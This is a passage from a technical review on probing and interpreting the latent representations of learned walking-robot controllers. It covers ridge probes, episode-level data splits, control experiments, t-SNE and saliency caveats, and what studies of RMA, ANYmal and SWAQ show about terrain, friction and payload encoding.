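Friction is also hard to infer because evidence of it appears intermittently. If a robot with a half-second history window slips once and then walks carefully, the slip drops out of the window after half a second, and the remaining readings may fit any floor that is not extremely slippery. LLA-MPPI handles such gaps by keeping its current simulator until another predicts better by a set margin. RMA's history encoder has no memory beyond its window, but its input includes the robot's past actions. If the robot steps differently after a slip, those steps could preserve some information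 about the floor after the slip has left the window.

A learned encoder can also learn to discount old readings when recent ones contradict them, whereas the average in LLA-MPPI weighs all steps equally. This may be why the student policies of Lee and colleagues benefited from two seconds of memory.

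## How is a latent decoded, and what makes the result credible?

Fitting a probe to a latent is routine. Most of the difficulty lies in ruling out other explanations for a good score.

### A probing study from start to finish

Suppose researchers want to know whether the estimated latent ẑ of a controller like RMA encodes friction. They freeze the controller's weights and run the controller in simulation for many episodes, drawing friction, payload, motor strength, terrain and commanded speed independently for each one. At every control step, they record ẑ and the true friction from the simulator.

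They set some episodes aside for testing and fit the probe to the others. The usual choice is a ridge regression, which predicts the friction y as a weighted sum of the latent's entries plus a constant. It picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ_i (y_i − wᵀẑ_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error, and the second penalises large weights. Without the penalty, two entries that rise and fall almost together could get huge weights of opposite sign that fit only noise. The researchers choose λ by trying several values on part of the training episodes. They rescale the entries to equal variance beforehand because the penalty applies equally to all weights.

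Finally, they predict the friction in the test episodes and compute

R² = 1 − Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ_i (y_i − ȳ_test)²

where ŷ_i is the probe's prediction and ȳ_test the mean of the true values in the test set. The denominator depends on how widely friction varies in the test, so the typical error in friction units should be reported too.

A target such as a height map has many numbers, and studies combine their R-squared scores in different ways. Pan and colleagues weight each score by the number's variance, while *UniLAP* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, takes a plain average. If one height has variance 9 and a score of 0.9, and another has variance 1 and a score of 0.1, weighting by variance gives 0.82 and the plain average gives 0.5.

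### A million samples but a thousand frictions

At 50 control steps per second, a 20-second episode has 1,000 steps, so 1,000 episodes give a million pairs of latent and friction value. But if friction stays fixed within each episode, they contain only 1,000 friction values. The most common error in probing is to put a random fifth of the pairs in the test set. Nearly every test sample then comes from an episode that also supplied about 800 training samples.

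Payload, motor strengths and commanded speed also stay fixed within an episode, and they can give that episode's latents a recognisable pattern. A flexible probe can learn which pattern goes with which friction value and score close to 1, even if friction has no effect on the latent. Consecutive latents are also nearly identical. RMA's encoder takes fifty steps as input, so neighbouring estimates share 49 of them.

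Linear probes are less prone to this, but not immune. In an idealised case, each episode has a single constant latent that is unrelated to friction. A least-squares fit with p latent entries and N episodes then has an expected R-squared of p/(N − 1) on its training data, and a random split by time step puts the same points in the test set. For 1,000 episodes, the expected R-squared is 0.01 for an 8-number latent, 0.06 for a 64-number latent and 0.26 for a 256-number hidden layer. For 300 episodes, it is 0.86 for the 256-number layer, even though the layer doesn't encode friction.

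The remedy is to assign whole episodes to either the training or the test set, and to split by episode when choosing λ too. Error bars should also be based on the number of episodes, not steps. With 200 test episodes and a true R-squared of 0.5, the standard error is roughly 0.05. Treating the 200,000 steps in those episodes as independent would give about 0.0016, and random differences between two controllers would look conclusive.

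Li, Geng and colleagues (*Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, 2026) avoid the problem by taking one sample per trajectory. Their system, SCOUT, controls a robot arm and revises a latent after each attempt at a task. They froze SCOUT and trained a probe to predict an uneven bar's centre of mass from the latent. They used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the trajectories serves once as the test set. R-squared was 0.982 for picking up the bar and 0.965 for pushing it. These scores describe latents at the moment of success, because the team excluded failed trajectories and those that succeeded at the first attempt. That left 621 of 800 trajectories for picking up and 630 of 800 for pushing.

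They also tested whether a latent records only the details of one trajectory. They adapted a latent on one door, then used it unchanged to control the arm at a differently shaped door that opened the same way. The policy's leading proposals matched the correct way of opening in 91% of cases, compared with 89% for a latent adapted on the second door and 26% without adaptation.

### Controls

A good score on unseen episodes shows that friction can be decoded from the latent, but not that the history encoder extracted it, that training was responsible, or that the probe is responding to friction itself. Each control below tests one alternative explanation.

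| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Same probe on the current observation | A single sensor reading already gives the property away, as trunk tilt may do for slope |
| Same probe on the raw history | The property was just as easy to read before the encoder processed the data |
| Same probe on an untrained encoder | Any network of this shape would pass the information on |
| Shuffled labels | The probe memorises, or the test data leak into training |
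| Matched gait phase, speed and command | The probe reads the style of walking |
| Several training seeds | The result belongs to one lucky training run |

The encoder can't add information about friction to the history. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) states this limit in general form as the data processing inequality. A linear probe may still score higher on the latent than on the raw-history control, because the encoder has put the information into a form that a weighted sum can read. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) reports this pattern in image classifiers, where deeper layers have no more information than earlier ones but linear probes perform better on them.

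RMA's raw history also has 2,100 numbers, which is a lot to fit with 800 training episodes, so a poor score on it may reflect too little data. Training a larger network directly on the history gives a fairer estimate of how much could have been extracted.

An untrained encoder has the same layers with random weights. A probe's score on its latent depends heavily on the latent's width, since 256 random combinations of the history preserve much more than eight do. *UniLAP* uses a similar baseline, a random projection of image features to the size of its latent, and also applies the same probe to an oracle teacher's latent as an upper reference. The R-squared for its policy latent was 62.4% of the teacher's on one dataset and 56.5% on another, and matched the teacher's on a third. For a walking robot, the privileged latent z could serve as a comparable upper reference.

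The shuffled-label control comes from research on language models. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it. A probe can only predict such labels by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, still recommends it.

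For walking data, researchers must shuffle the labels by episode, so that each episode takes another's friction value and keeps it for all 1,000 steps. If they shuffle individual time steps instead, no probe can learn the labels, so the control probe fails as expected even when steps from the same episode appear in both the training and test sets. For continuous targets, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats the shuffle ten times and reports how much lower the real probe's error is, as a fraction of the control error.

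Treating selectivity as a score assumes that a representation can't contain information about a random task, and *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reasonably questions that assumption. Its probe reached 74.48% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, though other tests suggested the opposite. The assumption is also doubtful for robots, because a latent that encodes payload and motor strength helps to identify the episode. A probe's success on random episode labels is therefore partly due to the latent, which makes shuffling better for detecting a leak than for ranking probes.

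### Properties that vary together

The study described above drew its conditions independently, but researchers can easily lose that independence, especially when they reuse training data. Many training programmes use a curriculum, which starts with easy conditions and makes them harder as the robot improves. Suppose a curriculum raises friction and terrain difficulty together, with a correlation of 0.8 in the recorded data. A latent that encodes terrain difficulty perfectly but does not encode friction would then give a friction R-squared of 0.8², or 0.64. Holding out whole episodes wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test episodes have the same correlation.

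A curriculum can also create such a link by accident. If it moves robots to harder terrain when they walk well, robots on floors with good grip tend to end up on the hardest terrain, even if friction was drawn at random. Falls have a similar effect, since episodes on slippery stairs end early and contribute fewer steps.

The best solution is to collect new data from the frozen controller, with every friction value combined with every terrain. If only the old data exist, researchers can shuffle the friction labels among episodes on similar terrain. A probe that scores as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones is relying on terrain. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses an equivalent test for language models, shuffling labels among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, which preserves whatever a probe could gain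 from position alone.

Collecting new data doesn't change what the encoder learned from its training curriculum. If slippery floors were always flat in training, the encoder may have learned to infer low friction from flat ground. Its latent would then mix the two, and a friction probe would score only moderately when friction and terrain are drawn independently.

*Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026) maps the recorded steps of three simulated walking bodies onto a plane and finds them arranged in rings that follow the gait cycle. Much of the variation in a walking controller's latent may likewise come from where the legs are in the stride. Comparing latents from the same point in the stride removes this variation.

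Matching speed is harder to interpret. The experimenter can easily use the same commanded speeds on every floor, but the actual speed depends partly on friction. If friction can still be decoded among steps with equal actual speed, the latent contains more than speed. If the decoding score drops sharply, the encoder may still have inferred friction correctly from how the robot slowed down.

The five random splits of the data in *UniLAP* show how much a score depends on the choice of test data, but not whether another training run would have produced a latent with the same content. Testing that takes more work, because it requires training controllers from different random seeds. Each controller also needs its own probe, since the coordinates of a latent can mean different things in different runs.

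### Linear or nonlinear probes

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. *Probing Graph Representations* (2023) summarises the case for linear probes, which is that information a simple model can extract is also easy for later processing to use. More complex probes extract more information, but may be fitting accidental patterns.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case, arguing that powerful probes and fine-tuning (further training of the network itself on the quantity of interest) can corrupt what researchers are trying to measure. Their method, PhyIP, fits a linear probe, with the same weights at every time step, to a frozen network and tests it on simulations whose parameters lie outside the training range. In one experiment, they tried to recover the gravitational force from a transformer trained only to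 predict orbits. The table gives the results on 50 such test sets.

| Method | Changes the network? | Mean percentage error | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw inputs | No | 65.2 | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on network (PhyIP) | No | 24.5 | 0.91 |
| Nonlinear probe on network | No | 22.5 | 0.88 |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | No | 12.1 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | Yes | 45.3 | 0.65 |
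| Fine-tuning the whole network | Yes | 81.5 | 0.05 |

Internò and colleagues no longer obtained the result after fine-tuning the whole network. The tuned network had partly lost its encoding of speed and radius but kept that of mass. They attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star's mass had a single value.

Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making it seem that a network already encodes physics it has not learned well. On simulated supernovae, none of their networks had learned the dynamics well, and the linear probe failed, with an error of 140%. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%.

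This is good evidence against using fine-tuning to find out what a network has learned. It is much weaker evidence against nonlinear probes, although Internò and colleagues call both methods invasive. A nonlinear probe can't alter a frozen network. In the orbit experiment it performed about as well as the linear probe, and on the supernovae its error was 126%, so it would not have hidden the failure. The main risk with a nonlinear probe is that it can memorise, an effect Hewitt and Liang measured.

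PhyIP also gives a bound on the linear probe's error. The bound grows with the network's own prediction error and with the curvature of the quantity being decoded. It assumes that the network predicts the next state and that the quantity can be computed from the state. The bound therefore doesn't apply to decoding friction from RMA's encoder, because the encoder doesn't predict states and friction is a hidden parameter of the walking simulator.

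The main reply to advocates of linear probes is that the policy itself is nonlinear and may use information that a weighted sum can't read. Rings in gait data suggest a simple example. Suppose two entries of a latent are

ẑ = (μ cos φ, μ sin φ)

where μ is the friction coefficient and φ the phase of the gait. The latent moves round a circle once per stride, and the radius of the circle is the friction. Over whole strides, both entries average zero on every floor, so a linear probe scores 0. A nonlinear probe can compute the radius and score 1, and so could the next layers of the policy. A linear probe fitted at a single phase would succeed too. This resembles the separate probes for each time step in the orbit experiment, which did better than the single fixed one.

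Internò and colleagues found a real case of this kind in the early layers of their transformer, where the nonlinear probe did better than the linear one. They list such entangled representations as a limitation of their method. A linear probe's score is best treated as a lower bound, so a low score doesn't show that the information is missing. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) formalises this lower bound for classification.

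*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) treats probing as a way to measure how much information one can extract from a representation. In a walking controller, the rest of the policy does the extracting, so a reasonable upper limit is a probe about as powerful as the policy's remaining layers. Running both linear and nonlinear probes takes little compute. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) added two nonlinear probes after a linear probe on a frozen image model became inaccurate for the most intense cases. The nonlinear probes also became less accurate on those cases, so the linear readout was probably not the cause.

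Nonlinear probes should also be small. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on random labels from 92.8% to 80.6%, while accuracy on the real task fell by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining such probes, didn't reliably help.

### Decoders that report uncertainty

One way to build a decoder that returns a distribution is to have it output a mean m and a standard deviation s, both computed from the latent, and to train it on

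(y − m)² / (2s²) + log s

A large s reduces the penalty for errors but raises the second term, so the loss is lowest when s matches the decoder's typical error. Researchers can check this match on held-out episodes. If the errors are roughly normal, about 68% of true values should lie within one s of the predicted mean.

The decoder that Lee and colleagues fitted to their student policy also estimated uncertainty about the terrain. This uncertainty stayed high after the robot had climbed a step, which they took as a sign that the policy anticipates rough ground. But the high uncertainty shows only that similar internal activity occurred on varied terrain in the decoder's training data, which doesn't establish that the policy prepares for rough ground.

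### Plots, maps and saliency

Many papers on walking robots present pictures of the latent instead of probe scores. The simplest is a plot of single entries over time. Kumar and colleagues threw a 5-kilogram load onto the A1's back and plotted entries of ẑ, which jumped and stayed changed. They concluded that the module had detected the payload. Such a plot is good evidence of when the latent changed, but knee torque changed too, as in the oil trial, so the plot can't show that the entries are specific to payload.

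Another popular visualization is a t-SNE map, which places high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. Chen and colleagues found a separate ring for each of four terrains in SLR's latent, with tails where the robot crossed from one terrain to the next. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024) shows six clusters for six terrains in the last hidden layer of a humanoid's controller.

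Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that one can't always infer the strength of clusters from such a map, because adding the same constant to all squared distances doesn't change which maps t-SNE can produce. Suppose squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them, so that points in different clusters are three times as far apart. After adding 1,000 to each, the distances differ by only 0.4%, but t-SNE can still produce the same map. Bergam and colleagues also show that adding a single point can destroy the visible clusters.

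Their proofs allow almost as many dimensions as there are points. Thousands of nearly equidistant points don't fit into SLR's twenty dimensions, so the most extreme cases don't apply to short latents. Distances between clusters on a t-SNE map still shouldn't be used as measurements. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) uses them this way when it attributes successful transfer between robots to the closeness of their clusters.

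Latents from different terrains can form well-separated clusters for reasons other than terrain. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) uses t-SNE to map a quadruped's latent actions from several terrains, and they cluster by gait, trot or bound. A robot that changes its gait on stairs would therefore produce a separate stair cluster even if its latent contained nothing else about stairs. If each terrain was recorded only once, the clusters may also reflect differences between individual runs. It would help to record several runs per terrain under the same command, and to test a classifier on held-out runs in the original latent space.

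Saliency maps show how strongly each input affects a network's output, often using derivatives. Lee and colleagues computed one for a moment when the robot's left front foot had been trapped, and it highlighted that leg's joint readings from when the foot got trapped. This suggests that the policy uses a record of the collision, but the map doesn't show which property, such as step height or contact force, the policy computes from those readings.

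Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use saliency maps for game-playing agents and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers. Only three of the claims had further experimental support. They also tested the popular belief that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball through a gap in the wall of bricks. The map highlighted the gap, but when they mirrored the wall, the highlighting did not move with it. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described saliency in this field as primarily an exploratory tool.

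Two checks make saliency more informative. The first, described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to randomise the network's layers one after another and recompute the map each time. A map that hardly changes does not depend on what the network learned. The second is to remove the highlighted inputs and run the robot again from the same starting point, as *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) does for policies that combine vision and language. Its rankings based on whole runs identified the inputs needed for success better than rankings based on the immediate change in action. The difference could be large for a walking robot, since a small change in one action may alter every later footfall.

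## What do the latents encode about terrain?

Direct evidence about terrain comes mainly from two blind controllers. Lee and colleagues decoded the latent of their ANYmal controller in 2020 and published the results as pictures. Pan and colleagues published probe scores in 2026, in more detail for a humanoid robot than for a quadruped.

### Decoding ANYmal's latent

Lee and colleagues froze their trained student and fitted a small decoder with one hidden layer of 196 units. The decoder predicts the teacher's privileged quantities, such as ground height, surface direction, foot contact and the external force on the trunk. It classifies each contact as yes or no and gives a standard deviation with its estimate of every other quantity.

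In one example, when the robot's left front foot catches on a step, the estimated ground height in front of the front legs rises, and so does its standard deviation. The estimated surface direction indicates a frontal collision. As the robot lifts its foot over the step, the estimated heights and directions adapt to the step's shape.

The rise in uncertainty at the collision makes sense. Until then, the robot has felt only level ground, so more level ground is a good guess. The collision rules this out but shows only that the obstacle is at least as high as the foot, which leaves a wide range of possible heights.

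In another scene, ANYmal pushes through dense vegetation, and the decoder outputs a force on the robot's trunk against the direction of travel. The simulator included external forces but no plants, so this is a reasonable estimate in an unfamiliar situation. The height estimates are also notably uncertain there, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the policy encodes roughness. They may be right, but the decoder learned its standard deviations on rigid simulated ground, and they don't report checking whether these match its errors elsewhere.

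All of these results are pictures of individual episodes. Lee and colleagues draw the estimated heights as ellipsoids around the feet and don't report R-squared, the error in centimetres or the number of misjudged contacts. The estimates clearly move in the right direction at the right time, but the pictures don't show whether the decoder typically gets the height of a step right to within 2 centimetres or 10.

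The pictures are harder to interpret because the decoder receives the robot's current observation as well as the 64-number latent. The observation includes the trunk's orientation, the joint angles and the joints' position errors over the last 20 milliseconds. A foot pressed against a step produces large position errors, so the decoder could detect the collision without the latent. Once the robot has stepped up, its joint angles show that one foot is higher than the others. Comparing the decoder with a second one fitted to the observation alone would have shown how much the latent adds.

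### A collision more than a stride old

The saliency analysis by Lee and colleagues partly fills this gap, because it covers readings too old to be in the current observation. For each past measurement i, they computed

M_i = Σ_j |∂r_z / ∂H_ij|

where r_z is the height the policy commands for a foot, and H_ij is the j-th of the 60 numbers in measurement i. A large M_i means that a small change in that old measurement would change how high the robot lifts its foot now.

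The foot hits the step at about 2.1 seconds. M stays high for that moment of contact as the robot steps up, and a map computed at 3.4 seconds still highlights the left front leg's joint readings from the collision. Those readings are by then 1.3 seconds old, or about 1.6 strides at ANYmal's basic stepping frequency. For comparison, Lee and colleagues plot a curve for flat ground at similar points in the stride, which helps rule out a general sensitivity to readings of that age.

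This is better evidence of memory than the decoder pictures, because it shows that the commanded foot height depends on a collision that a half-second window like RMA's would no longer contain. The robot's movements are consistent with this. ANYmal lifts its left front foot to at most 12.9 centimetres on flat ground, but to as much as 22.5 after the foot catches on a step. It lifts its right hind foot to at most 9.1 centimetres on flat ground, but to as much as 15.9 when the front legs are above the step. The trunk's tilt, which the robot can measure directly, could also contribute to the higher lift of the hind foot.

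### Terrain as a training target

SWAQ, the controller from Pan and colleagues, has no teacher. It receives one observation per control step, 50 times a second, and a recurrent layer of 256 units carries information from earlier steps. A second network layer, the shared trunk, turns the recurrent layer's output into another 256 numbers, written u here.

Two paths branch off from u. The policy head, which has hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, computes the joint targets. During training only, a decoder also uses u to predict the body's velocity, a noise-free version of the observation and a map of ground heights, all for the next control step. The humanoid's map has 54 points. The total loss is

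L = L_PPO + λ ‖W(y_{t+1} − ŷ_{t+1})‖²

L_PPO is the objective of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The vector y contains the true values of the three targets, and ŷ contains the decoder's predictions. W puts the quantities on comparable scales, and λ sets the weight of the prediction term. This term trains the decoder, the recurrent layer and the shared trunk, but not the policy head. The finished controller runs without the decoder.

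The loss trains u to contain ground heights, so the open questions are how accurate they are and whether they are still present in the policy head, where the loss doesn't directly reward keeping them.

### Why stairs come out as ramps

The reconstructed heights follow the terrain's overall profile on level ground and both up and down stairs. They are less accurate around the edges of steps, where the decoder tends to replace the sudden change in height with something close to a ramp. Pan and colleagues attribute this to squared error, which favours predicting the average of the plausible terrains.

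Suppose the robot's motion shows that a step 12 centimetres high begins somewhere in the next 30 centimetres, with every position equally likely. At a distance of d centimetres, the step has already begun with probability d/30, so the estimate with the smallest squared error is

height(d) = 12 × d/30

This gives estimated heights of 4, 6 and 12 centimetres at distances of 10, 15 and 30 centimetres. These estimates form an even ramp, although none of the possible terrains contains one. At 15 centimetres the true height is either 0 or 12, so the estimate of 6 must be wrong.

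A decoder like the one from Lee and colleagues would output a mean of 6 centimetres there with a standard deviation of 6. The standard deviation indicates the uncertainty, but not that only two heights are possible. A smooth reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that u lacks information about the edge. A decoder that gave a probability for each possible edge position might recover more from the same 256 numbers.

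### From first impact to an estimated slope

Pan and colleagues also tracked the reconstruction as the simulated humanoid first made contact with a staircase. They summarised the reconstructed map by its forward grade, the angle at which the ground rises ahead. The true value was about 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees.

| Time after first impact | What happens | Estimated forward grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The left foot hits the first riser with a horizontal force of 790 newtons | 0.175 rad |
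| From 0.3 s | The right foot makes repeated, much weaker impacts | Rising |
| 0.42 s | The estimate overshoots | Above 0.5 rad |
| 0.52 s | The reconstructed map shows a coherent ascent | Not given |
| 1.0 s onwards | The left foot has support on the first tread | Moving towards 0.3 rad |

At the first impact, the reconstructed map is still nearly flat and its error reaches a local peak. The controller has no force sensors, so it can detect the collision only from joint and body motion. It needs several contacts before the estimate settles.

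The overshoot may have the same cause as the result on ramps. A foot that hits a riser 5 centimetres above the ground shows only that the riser is higher than that. Training included risers of up to 25 centimetres, so if all heights between 5 and 25 were equally likely, the average would be 15 centimetres. With treads of 31.5 centimetres, the middle of the training range, that gives a grade of about 0.44 radians. A staircase with the same treads and a grade of 0.3 radians has risers of only 9.7 centimetres. The estimate would stay too high until a foot reached the top of the step, which is roughly when the observed estimate begins to improve.

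The decoder may also, or instead, be less reliable during unusual motion, and another test by Pan and colleagues gives this some support. They replaced the real observations with the decoder's predictions and fed these back to the policy for 50 control steps, or one second. When the test started during steady climbing, the predicted robot kept moving forward with alternating legs. When it started just after the first impact, the predicted robot ended in a badly unbalanced pose. Pan and colleagues caution that this doesn't predict a real fall, because the prediction errors accumulate. Still, the predictions were clearly less consistent after an unexpected collision.

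The timeline describes a single contact event, so the delay of about a second isn't a general figure. But the timeline shows why an R-squared averaged over entire walks can mislead. The average combines the approach, when a blind robot can't sense the stairs, with the unsettled half second after impact and the steady climb that follows. Scores grouped by time since first contact would show how quickly the estimate becomes usable.

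### What the probe scores mean

For their probes, Pan and colleagues froze the policy and fitted ridge regressions to u and to both hidden layers of the policy head, using different simulated environments for training and testing. They probed each quantity in two versions, the true value from the simulator and the value reconstructed by SWAQ's own decoder. These are the humanoid's scores at the second hidden layer, the last one before the action:

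| Quantity | R-squared for the true value | R-squared for the reconstructed value |
|---|---|---|
| Height map, 54 points | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Forward grade | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Linear velocity of the body | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Angular velocity of the body | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Joint velocities | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Whole observation, 50 numbers | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The scores for true values measure how much the layer encodes about the world. The R-squared of 0.66 for forward grade means that the probe's typical error is 58% of the error from always guessing the mean. For the height map, it is 68%. The layer therefore contains real but coarse information about the terrain.

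In their appendix, Pan and colleagues relate reconstruction error to the minimum information u must contain. The same reasoning applies to a probe. If forward grade were normally distributed, an R-squared of 0.66 would imply at least ½ log₂(1/0.34), or 0.78 bits, of information about it. That is slightly less than the one bit provided by the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, such as whether the ground rises or falls.

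Probes on u score high on reconstructed values partly because the decoder computes those values from u. A probe only has to approximate another small network with the same input, so it could score close to 1 even if every reconstructed height were wrong. The reconstruction is also smoother than the real terrain, and a few numbers, such as average height and slope, may describe most of it.

A high score is less guaranteed at the second hidden layer, because the policy head could have discarded the reconstruction. Pan and colleagues reasonably consider the reconstruction's persistence there their key result. But without the same probe on a policy head with random weights, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.92 score is due to training.

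Comparing the two scores gives a rough idea of where terrain information is missing. Suppose the decoder outputs exactly the average true height for each value of u, which is what training with squared error aims for. Its remaining errors are then uncorrelated with anything computed from u, and the scores multiply:

R²_true = R²_decoder × R²_reconstructed

Dividing 0.54 by 0.92 gives the decoder an R-squared of about 0.59 for the height map, and the same calculation gives 0.71 for forward grade. On this estimate, 41% of the variance in height is missing from the decoder's output, while only 8% of the variance in that output is no longer linearly readable at the end of the policy head. Much of the missing 41% may be terrain that the robot hasn't touched yet, which no encoder could recover. The calculation is approximate because a real decoder isn't a perfect average and SWAQ's decoder predicts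 one control step ahead.

The combined scores also hide differences between individual numbers. The whole observation scores 0.97, but its joint velocities score only 0.50. Pan and colleagues weight each number by its variance, so these scores imply that joint velocities supply at most about 6% of the total variance. The height map's score could also hide large differences between points near the feet and points further ahead. Separate scores for each of the 54 points would show whether the map is accurate where the robot has already stepped.

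Pan and colleagues also trained the same network without the terrain or robot-state targets. This reduced version made less progress on difficult terrain, but they report probe scores only for the full version. Probing the reduced version would show how much terrain information a network acquires from learning to walk alone. That is the more interesting question for most quadruped controllers, which were never trained to predict a height map.

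### The same probes on a quadruped

The appendix repeats the probes on a separately trained policy for the Unitree Go1, with similar overall results. Reconstructed terrain is easier to decode than true terrain, and forward grade is again the best-encoded single description of the terrain.

The linear probe for the true signed step edge, one of the terrain descriptions tested, has a negative R-squared. This means the probe found a relationship in the training environments that failed in the test environments. With a strong enough penalty on its weights, it would have predicted the mean and scored about 0. A linear probe can therefore read the general slope of a staircase from the policy, but could not recover this description of the edge. This fits the smoothing in the humanoid's height maps and the lack of evidence about an edge before contact. A nonlinear probe might do better.

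At the second hidden layer, the true direction of gravity relative to the body scores 0.85 on the Go1 and 0.69 on the humanoid. The reconstructed height map scores 0.72 on the Go1 and 0.92 on the humanoid. Pan and colleagues suggest that the Go1 organises terrain information more around the tilt of its body, while the humanoid represents the local ground more explicitly.

The humanoid's lower tilt score may simply reflect less variation in its tilt. Suppose a probe estimates the tilt of both robots with a typical error of 2 degrees. If the humanoid's tilt has a standard deviation of 3.6 degrees and the Go1's has 5.2, the probe would score 0.69 and 0.85 respectively, even though both estimates are equally precise. A quadruped's body may well tilt more on stairs than a humanoid's, which has to stay upright. The height comparison uses reconstructed values, so it is weak evidence of how well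 either network represents the actual ground. Reporting errors in degrees and centimetres would make the comparison much clearer.

Few studies report scores for terrain probes on other blind quadrupeds, and controllers with less terrain supervision would be better test cases. *BarlowWalk* (2025) controls a two-legged robot and gives terrain information to the critic but not to the policy's encoder. *RAIWAY* (2026) controls a two-legged robot with large wheels and trains its latent on privileged information about contact. Recovering the height of upcoming ground from either latent with a probe would be more surprising than finding it in SWAQ.

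### Terrain clusters or gait clusters?

*Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* describes a transformer controller for Digit, a 45-kilogram humanoid. The network first learned to predict recorded walking on flat ground, then learned to handle uneven ground through reinforcement learning. Its input covers only 16 time steps, about a third of a second. A t-SNE map of its last hidden layer, recorded on six terrains, showed six clear clusters, one for each terrain.

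Neither training stage used terrain labels or a height map as a target for this layer, so the clusters suggest that a network can learn to distinguish terrains just by learning to walk on them. In that respect, they are more interesting than SWAQ's scores. However, the clusters could reflect the robot's gait on each terrain rather than the terrain itself. The layer feeds a small output network that computes target angles and gains for the motors, so if the robot needs different commands on different terrains, the layer's activity has to differ too.

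The same paper shows that Digit's gait does change with slope, as its hip and knee angles follow different paths over a stride on flat, uphill and downhill ground. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, found that the internal activity of recurrent controllers is structured and low-dimensional during walking. In a space with so few effective dimensions, a change of stride could easily produce separate clusters.

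Comparing a hard trail with sand comes closer to separating the two explanations. Digit's hip moved through the same angles on both surfaces, but its motor applied more torque on sand. If the latents for the two surfaces formed separate clusters, the hip's movement couldn't be the reason, but the motor commands still could be. Under the usual control rule, a joint with the same angle and speed produces more torque only if its target or gains change, and the network outputs both. The last layer would therefore differ between trail and sand even if it contained only the next command.

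A better test would be to predict the terrain from the motor commands alone, then from the commands and the latent together, on walks that the probe hasn't seen. Any improvement would come from terrain information in the latent that the commands don't contain. SWAQ also needs this test, because the layer that scores 0.54 for true ground heights feeds directly into the action. If the commands predicted those heights equally well, the score might reflect only how the robot moves its legs on stairs.

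## What do the latents encode about friction, payload and the robot's body?

Probe scores like those Pan and colleagues published for terrain are hard to find for friction, payload or the robot's body. Most of the evidence comes from a few recordings on real robots and from networks trained to output a force or a friction coefficient directly.

### Two entries on oil, two under a load

For the oil trial, Kumar and colleagues plotted the first and fifth entries of RMA's estimated latent ẑ. They smoothed both with a median filter, which removes brief spikes by replacing each value with the median of its neighbours. Both entries jump when the robot slips and stay shifted after its gait recovers.

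The lasting shift in ẑ is more informative than the initial jump. RMA's history encoder takes only the last half second as input, so half a second after the robot recovers, that input no longer includes the disturbed steps. If ẑ is still shifted then, the robot must still be walking differently than it does on dry floor. The feet may keep sliding a little, and the knee torque stays higher.

The latent may also stay shifted because it changes the robot's actions, which are part of the encoder's next input. This loop could hold ẑ in its new position even if the floor no longer affected the readings much. One could test this by letting the robot walk off the oil and measuring how quickly the entries return to their old values. If they returned as soon as the window contained only dry steps, ẑ would be following the floor closely.

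The trial is therefore evidence of a lasting response to the changed conditions. It doesn't show that ẑ contains a friction value, because it compares only two surfaces. A latent that only separated "slipping" from "not slipping" would give the same plot. Testing whether the entries change in proportion to friction, or at least in the right order, would require several surfaces of known friction.

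Kumar and colleagues plotted the latent's second and seventh entries instead for the run in which they threw a 5-kilogram load onto the A1's back. The trunk dipped when the load landed and then regained its height, but the two entries stayed shifted. Since the shift outlasted the half-second window, it can't be only a trace of the impact.

Each plot shows only two of the eight entries, so we can't conclude that the first and fifth represent friction and the second and seventh represent payload. The first and fifth may have jumped under the load as well. There are 28 possible pairs, and the plotted ones may have been chosen because they moved most visibly. The individual entries also have no natural meaning, for the reason given when RMA was introduced.

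Comparing the whole latent would be more useful. Let d_oil be the average change in all eight entries on oil, and d_load the average change under the load. The cosine of the angle between them is

cos θ = (d_oil · d_load) / (‖d_oil‖ ‖d_load‖)

A cosine near 1 would mean that oil and load shift the latent in the same direction, perhaps because both make the knees work harder, while a cosine near 0 would make the two effects easy to tell apart. Repeated runs would show how much these directions vary by chance. Kumar and colleagues need a comparison of this kind to support their conclusion that the module detected a slip in one case and a payload in the other.

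### Does a force encoder contain only force?

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PA-LOCO*, tried to keep different properties apart by design. Their teacher for a Go1 quadruped has three privileged encoders:

| Encoder | What it receives |
|---|---|
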